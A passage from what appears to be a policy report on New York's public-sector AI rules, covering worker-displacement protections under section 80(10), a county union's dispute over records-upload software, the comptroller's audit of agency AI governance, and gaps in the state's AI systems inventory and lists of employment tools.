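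The intake example supports this argument. Section 80(10) has no exception for consent, retraining or guaranteed pay, so the county could not make the change even if every clerk agreed that the helpline was a better use of their time. A law aimed only at layoffs and pay cuts would allow the change.

The claim about "almost any task" goes too far, though, because the definition has gaps and new work may be automated. Much of the institute's evidence also concerns assistants that people use while keeping their jobs and duties. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 14 per cent on average with an AI assistant, an experiment in which professionals finished writing tasks about 40 per cent faster, and a British trial in which civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. These gains resemble those of the drafting assistant, which section 80(10)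 probably allows. The Alan Turing Institute estimated that 84 per cent of the British central government's complex but repetitive transactions were highly automatable, which is more relevant to the transfer rule.

New York has continued to adopt AI under the law. In autumn 2025, after the protections for state workers had begun, ITS gave more than 1,200 users in eight agencies, including the Department of Labor and the Department of Health, access to AI Pro, an assistant built on Google's Gemini model. In an announcement on 6 April 2026, reproduced in NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence [AI] education and training now available* (2026), the governor offered the tool to the more than 50 agencies and entities that ITS supports, and AI training to the whole state workforce. Three quarters of the pilot's participants said they had saved time. They used the assistant for tasks such as writing policy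 briefs, summarising long reports and combining duplicate documents.

Employees already did this kind of work, so AI Pro would be suspect under the broadest reading of the transfer rule wherever the work affected the public. The state evidently does not read the rule that way. PEF invited the state's chief information officer, Dru Rai, to its June summit, where he said AI was already embedded in many common state applications.

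In July 2026 Hochul also ordered agencies to review their regulations, fees and boards, using AI to help identify rules the state could simplify or remove, according to PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI-Assisted Regulatory Overhaul to Cut Red Tape* (2026). The administration called it the largest regulatory review in state history. Section 80(10) is unlikely to block this review, because a one-off project on that scale is hard to describe as a duty that employees currently perform.

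These examples show that the law does not block AI generally, but they do not show whether it blocks the most valuable uses. In both, AI helps staff with analysis and writing. The Manhattan Institute predicted that agencies would confine AI to uses that do not change work assignments, which is consistent with the record so far. But the institute does not identify any project that an agency abandoned or redesigned because of section 80(10). Agencies may be avoiding intake systems for other reasons, including cost and the risk of errors.

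### The Nassau County dispute

The clearest example of a New York union contesting automation in government is a case brought under bargaining law. On 26 September 2025 CSEA's Local 830 filed a charge against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office with the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), the state agency that rules on labour disputes in government. Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, reported that the union objected to "a robotic process" supplied by SVAM, a technology company. For ten years union members had uploaded police records, court outcomes and material for defence lawyers, usually at night and often on overtime. The union said that the office had given this work to the software without negotiating, and it asked PERB to order the office to stop and to pay the lost wages.

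More than 200 members and supporters joined a "Rally Against the Bot" that October. In *CSEA to county*, an article for the union, Bowie called the software a "blatant violation" of the contract, but the union's complaint acknowledged that the contract did not expressly prohibit the system. The District Attorney's Office declined to comment to Newsday.

Section 80(10) did not name county employees when the union filed its charge. The Manhattan Institute says a similar charge could now also rely on the statute. That is possible, but the union would face several difficulties. Software sold as robotic process automation often repeats fixed steps, and such software would fall under the exclusion for rule-based systems. The office could also argue that uploading records does not influence any outcome for the public. The ban on partial displacement would not help with lost overtime, but the transfer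 rule might, since it protects duties regardless of when employees perform them. The older duty to bargain has no such definition of AI and may give the union a stronger case.

### Enforcing the protections

No published ruling has yet interpreted section 80(10). The Manhattan Institute searched court decisions, PERB decisions and public administrative records and found no formal dispute under the law. CSEA's August digest (2026) summarises recent grievance awards and PERB rulings involving the union, and neither it nor the June digest includes any about AI. Complaints may still have been filed, because charges and grievances usually become public only when they are decided, often a year or more after filing.

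Section 80(10) sets no penalty, names no agency to enforce it and gives workers no express right to sue. A union's most developed option is to file a charge with the Public Employment Relations Board under the Taylor Law, which governs collective bargaining in New York's public sector. Section 80(10) is not part of the Taylor Law, so the union would probably have to argue that the employer transferred union members' work without bargaining, and cite the section in support.

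A recent case that did not involve AI shows how PERB handles such claims. A school district in Newburgh brought in county social workers to counsel students, work that the district's own staff did. The New York Appellate Division's *Matter of Board of Education of the Newburgh Enlarged City School District* (2025) explains that the union had to show that its members alone had performed the work and that the reassigned tasks were substantially similar. PERB found for the union and ordered the district to return the work to its members. In November 2025 the court upheld the decision and granted enforcement.

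The same test could help employees whose work moves to software, if PERB accepts that software can take over bargaining unit work as outside staff can. Timing is a problem, however. CSEA's June digest describes a case in which PERB upheld the dismissal of a charge because the employee had not filed it within four months of losing her job. The Newburgh dispute concerned clinics that the district kept open after a grant expired in 2017, and the court ruled eight years later. If a case took that long today, section 80(10) would expire before it was decided.

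A union can also file a grievance under its contract, which usually leads to arbitration. A specific contract clause may be easier to enforce than the statute. For instance, CUNY's agreement with the Professional Staff Congress requires the instructor of record for every course to hold an instructional staff title. CUNY would breach that clause if it made an AI system the instructor of record, whether or not the system met the statutory definition. PERB sometimes defers to the grievance process. It did so, with both sides' consent, when CSEA accused the Mount Vernon school district of contracting out union members' work.

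A worker or union could instead ask a court to overturn an employer's decision on the ground that it violates section 80(10). They would do this through an article 78 proceeding, the usual way to challenge a New York government body. This may be the best option for an employee whose union will not act, because employers owe the duty to bargain to the union, not to individual workers.

All of these options depend on someone noticing the system, and section 80(10) does not require employers to give notice before introducing one. A bill that Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in April 2026 would require public employers to notify unions at least twelve months before they begin to buy or deploy AI that changes the nature of employees' work or eliminates job functions (New York State Senate, 2026). Employers would then have to bargain over the purchase, the AI's introduction and a transition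 plan for the affected workers.

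## The AI inventory and agency disclosures in practice

In April 2025, three months before state agencies were legally required to report their AI systems, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York governs its own use of AI. He found that central guidance was inadequate and that the Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) had no list of the systems in use. ITS published its first list that December. It contains 19 systems and omits several that the state is publicly known to use.

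### The comptroller's audit

The auditors examined the state's AI policy and how four agencies applied it: the Office for the Aging and the departments of Corrections and Community Supervision, Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Transportation. They questioned officials and vendors and looked at contracts. Their review covered January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

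The NYS Office of Information Technology Services' policy, *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), required agencies to assess the risks of their AI systems and to have people oversee them. According to *Catching the AI Wave* (2024), a summary by ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies, agency leaders also had to approve each system and record it in an inventory, and no system could make a final decision automatically. On paper, these rules came close to the human review that the 2024 act would have required.

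In an announcement carried by NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second* (2025), DiNapoli mainly criticized the policy for leaving agencies to decide for themselves what counted as responsible use. The policy referred them to federal guidelines for detail. Only two sentences dealt with bias, and they didn't cover the data used to set up a system or the monitoring of systems already running. ITS told the auditors that agencies were responsible for their own risk assessments and compliance, but ITS had no mechanism for checking either.

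ITS learned of a system only when an agency asked to buy one or needed support, so it relied on agencies to recognise when they had AI. The Office for the Aging was unsure whether the policy covered the voice-activated companion device it gives older people, which starts conversations and remembers what they say. The policy did cover it. The only person overseeing the device was the older person using it. Officials considered the vendor responsible for accurate and appropriate responses, but the contract contained no such term, and they did not know whether the vendor could use the recordings to build other products. They showed the auditors satisfaction surveys reporting a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among users in 2023. Such surveys may show that people value the device, but not whether its answers are safe or correct.

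The corrections department uses AI software to monitor prisoners' phone calls. The department's contract for the software had no terms on reducing bias, although a false alert could expose a prisoner to further investigation. The vendor described its safeguards to the auditors, but the department did not measure the system's error rate and so could not tell whether the safeguards worked. At the transportation department, the auditors could not establish whether the system they had selected used AI. That system's vendor said the product used AI for other clients but not for the department.

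The DMV had the most developed governance, with an AI committee and internal policies on risk. It had also written its own definition of AI and decided that its facial recognition software did not meet that definition. It made this decision without consulting ITS, whose definition expressly covered computer vision.

None of the four agencies had reviewed its systems for accuracy, reliability and bias, and only the DMV had a policy requiring such reviews. All had trained staff to operate their systems, but none had covered the risk of inaccurate or biased output in that training. Four agencies out of roughly 100 are too few to show how common these failings were, but the weaknesses in the central policy affected every agency that relied on it.

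DiNapoli made seven recommendations, including more detailed guidance and training from ITS and a joint review of the DMV's facial recognition system. ITS said it was considering improvements and preparing training materials. The DMV generally disagreed with the findings but accepted the recommendations, while the other three agencies generally agreed with the audit.

Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reported that the comptroller also planned a bill to require regular independent audits of agencies' AI. In an opinion article the next month, excerpted in Randall's *New York State needs better oversight* (2025), he argued that the state's new law would work only with consistent implementation and rigorous oversight. His office has since followed up on a separate 2023 audit of New York City, and City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement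 in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partially carried out his recommendations after three years. There is no sign yet of a similar follow-up on the state agencies.

### What the first inventory contains

ITS posted the inventory on the state's open data website on 30 December 2025, the date set by section 103-e. Agencies had begun reporting in March, before that section took effect, and New York Focus attributes the reporting to the ITS policy. Since July 2025 state law has also required the inventory, so ITS could not now abolish it by changing its policy.

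NY Open Data's catalogue record, *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), lists five data fields: the agency, the vendor, the product, the system's main AI capability, and a description of its purpose and use. None covers error rates, training data or the person who supervises the system, all of which the repealed impact assessments would have addressed.

Thirteen agencies reported the 19 systems. New York Focus describes eight of them:

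| Agency | Tool | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Department of State | Google Translate | Translating forms |
| Office for the Aging | Companion robots | Reducing loneliness among older people |
| DMV | Two separate tools | Verifying documents and translating forms |
| Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Dataminr | Monitoring for threats |
| Department of Labor | Eightfold | Matching job seekers with employers |
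| Higher Education Services Corporation | AI-generated narration | Instructional materials |
| Office for People With Developmental Disabilities | Driver-monitoring software | Detecting distracted driving |

Three of the products have led to litigation: Eightfold over its screening of job applicants, the narration over alleged voice theft, and the driver-monitoring software over privacy, in a case that settled for $4.25 million in 2025. Even these short entries therefore have some value, because people who see that a state agency uses one of these products can ask what it has done about the issues raised in those lawsuits.

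ITS attached two qualifications. In one, it notes that the inventory leaves out "back-office or purely internal AI tools". The statute has no such exception, and software can influence decisions about the public even if the public never sees it. An agency that relied on the note alone could leave out a system that the law requires it to report.

The exclusion would probably also cover AI Pro, the state's general-purpose assistant. Sofi (2026) notes in *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* that staff in the pilot also used it to process agency work. If an employee asks AI Pro to summarise an applicant's file, that use is hard to call purely internal.

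The second qualification is a disclaimer that ITS has not "independently validated" the entries. *Testimony of Dru Rai* (Rai, 2026), prepared for a budget hearing on 12 February, cites the inventory as evidence of New York's commitment to transparent AI but does not mention the disclaimer. Under questioning, Rai, the ITS director, acknowledged that 19 entries seemed low. He was not sure whether this was because submissions had been withheld over safety or privacy concerns, but he guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be".

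His uncertainty is surprising, because agencies can request omissions but ITS decides whether to grant them. Its spokesman, Scott Reif, did not tell New York Focus how many agencies had submitted systems or which agencies had to take part. Publishing the number of withheld entries would reveal little about the systems and show how much of the shortfall is due to withholding.

### Why known systems are missing

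A system can be missing from the inventory because it falls outside the statutory definition, its user is not a state agency, ITS withheld the entry, or the agency did not report it. The likely cause varies among the several omissions New York Focus identified.

The DMV has used facial recognition to detect fraud since 2010, but the inventory lists only its document and translation tools. The DMV most likely never reported the software because it still held that it was not AI. This is an inference, as the department did not respond to New York Focus. The software fits the definition in Section 103-e, because the section covers computer vision and a match that leads to a fraud investigation is an assessment of an individual. The entry may instead have been withheld, but that would have achieved little because the comptroller had already discussed the system in public.

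The State Police does not appear in the inventory, even though it is a state agency. Contract records show that it uses Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service that critics say has been used to watch protesters, and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services reported the same product. A police spokesperson said the force uses it "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations". That might support a weak argument that the alerts do not meaningfully influence anything, but the definition covers law enforcement and emergency services, and another agency evidently thought the product qualified. Withholding is more plausible here than at the DMV, because the Freedom of Information Law protects some police records. Neither the police nor ITS would clarify whether the force had submitted anything, so it is unclear whether its disclosures were withheld or never made.

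The case of the Office of Children and Family Services is less clear. It has publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers. New York Focus says the reporting mandate should cover contractors, but section 103-e refers only to "state agency artificial intelligence systems". The original ITS policy did cover contractors, but only when they used state-administered technology, which might not include a subcontractor's own software. The office could also have regarded a training tool as internal, although the statute gives child welfare decisions as an example of an activity that affects the public. The office did not comment.

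At least seven county social services departments use chatbots to handle calls about benefits. The simplest explanation for the chatbots' absence from the inventory is that section 103-e covers state agencies and does not extend to local government. However, Onondaga County said that it had not taken part in 2025 but planned to join the next round. The other six counties did not reply. New York Focus also reports that the mandate applies to some local bodies that work closely with state agencies. If so, that duty must come from ITS policy or guidance, because the statute does not contain it.

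One agency, the Division of Criminal Justice Services, did give a reason. Its spokesman said ITS had determined that the division "did not employ any technology products" that met the definition of AI. The division pays for local police technology, including licence plate readers, through a grant programme to which the governor added $75 million in July 2026. It does not track how grant recipients use AI, and local police forces that use it have no duty to report to the inventory, so state money can pay for an AI system that does not appear on any state list.

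Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists attributes much of the inconsistency to ambiguous guidance. She recommends a clearer definition of reportable uses, specific procedures, and guidance for each sector. These changes would help with caseworker monitoring and chatbots, but much less with facial recognition, which the definition already covers. In that case, ITS would have to challenge the agency's answer, and section 103-e lets it demand the information it needs to do so.

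Langevin and Gonzalez both consider the federal inventory more successful. Federal agencies must determine whether a use could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety, and higher-impact uses get further review. According to the Manhattan Institute, federal agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses in 2025, although this total is not directly comparable with New York's because the federal government is much larger. Other states have struggled too. California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way last year, despite public controversies over several programmes.

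Reif defended New York's record as "extraordinary" and said ITS had recently given agencies more documentation and training, without providing details.

### Who assesses the risks

ITS has revised its AI policy twice since January 2024, in March 2025 and June 2026. It made the first revision in response to the comptroller's findings, which it had evidently seen before he published them in April 2025.

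The June revision changed who must report to the inventory from "state entities" to "state agencies". The original policy defined state entities by combining an executive order's definition of "State Government" with the State Technology Law's definition of a state agency. The narrower term is closer to the wording of section 103-e, but it may exempt bodies that only the executive order covered. ITS has not clarified whether the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's subway, must report. The separate duty to list employment tools is clearer because its definition of a state agency expressly includes public authorities.

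The revision also dropped the provision for joint risk assessments with ITS, leaving agencies to assess risks largely on their own. This restores the arrangement the comptroller had criticised, in which the agency that wants a system also judges its risks.

The state can also use its contracts to set limits on AI vendors. Sofi describes standard clauses that bar vendors from training on state data, require 90 days' written notice before deployment and let the state demand an independent audit. The comptroller's findings on the companion device and the phone-monitoring software show why such terms matter. But the clauses help only if the state includes and enforces them, and Sofi found nothing in the public announcements of AI Pro that shows whether they apply to Google.

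### The Labor Department's Eightfold tool

The Department of Labor uses Eightfold's software in its Virtual Career Center, a free service on which employers post jobs, search for candidates and track them through recruitment. More than 800,000 job seekers have signed up, according to Eightfold's *Using cutting-edge technology to help employers fill key roles*.

Workers sued Eightfold on 20 January 2026, three weeks after the inventory appeared. They allege that the company compiles data from social media and other online sources and sells employers tools that rank candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They argue that the resulting profiles are consumer reports under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would entitle applicants to correct mistakes. *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*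 (Kulp, 2026) compares this theory to requiring a credit rating agency to explain a low score. Eightfold disputes the claims.

The lawsuit raises questions that a risk assessment should answer, such as where the data about a job seeker comes from and whether she can correct it, though it does not establish that New York's service works as the plaintiffs describe. The department told New York Focus that it had completed an assessment to make sure the tool complied with ITS policy, and that Eightfold would "augment" its existing job matching. It did not say whether it had taken further precautions because of the lawsuit or received any direction from ITS.

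At the February hearing, Gonzalez asked Rai how ITS was managing such risks. Rai answered that ITS was there to help but that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk". The June revision added that position to the policy. The department met its statutory duty by reporting the tool to the inventory, and it does not have to publish the risk assessment it did under the policy.

It is debatable whether Eightfold also belongs on the department's own list of employment tools. Section 402 applies to any agency that "utilizes" software to materially automate or replace human decisions about employment, including "selection for recruitment", and it does not say that the jobs must be in government. But the title of Article 4 refers to employment decisions "in state government", and the private employer, not the department, decides whom to hire. The reading that excludes Eightfold seems more natural,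 but a job seeker who wants the tool listed could argue for the other.

### Employment-tool lists and the December 2026 deadline

State agencies' first lists of employment tools were due on 30 December 2025, the same day as the inventory. General web searches turn up no published list from any agency, but lists could be on pages of agency websites that search engines miss.

Compliance is hard to check because each agency publishes its own list on its own site, and section 402 does not require anyone to collect the lists or provide a central index. Agencies that do not use such a tool also do not have to publish a statement saying so. Anyone who finds no list therefore cannot tell whether the agency has nothing to disclose, has interpreted "materially automate or replace" narrowly, or has missed the deadline.

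The second inventory and the agencies' second lists are due on 30 December 2026. If Onondaga County took part as planned, its chatbot may appear. An entry for the DMV's facial recognition system would suggest that ITS had resolved the disagreement over what counts as AI.

Covered entities must publish their first lists of employment tools by the same day. Among them, municipal governments and school districts outside New York City employed about 452,000 full-time workers in 2022, according to the Manhattan Institute. The lists could therefore cover far more workplaces than the state's own, depending on how much disclosure these bodies consider feasible.
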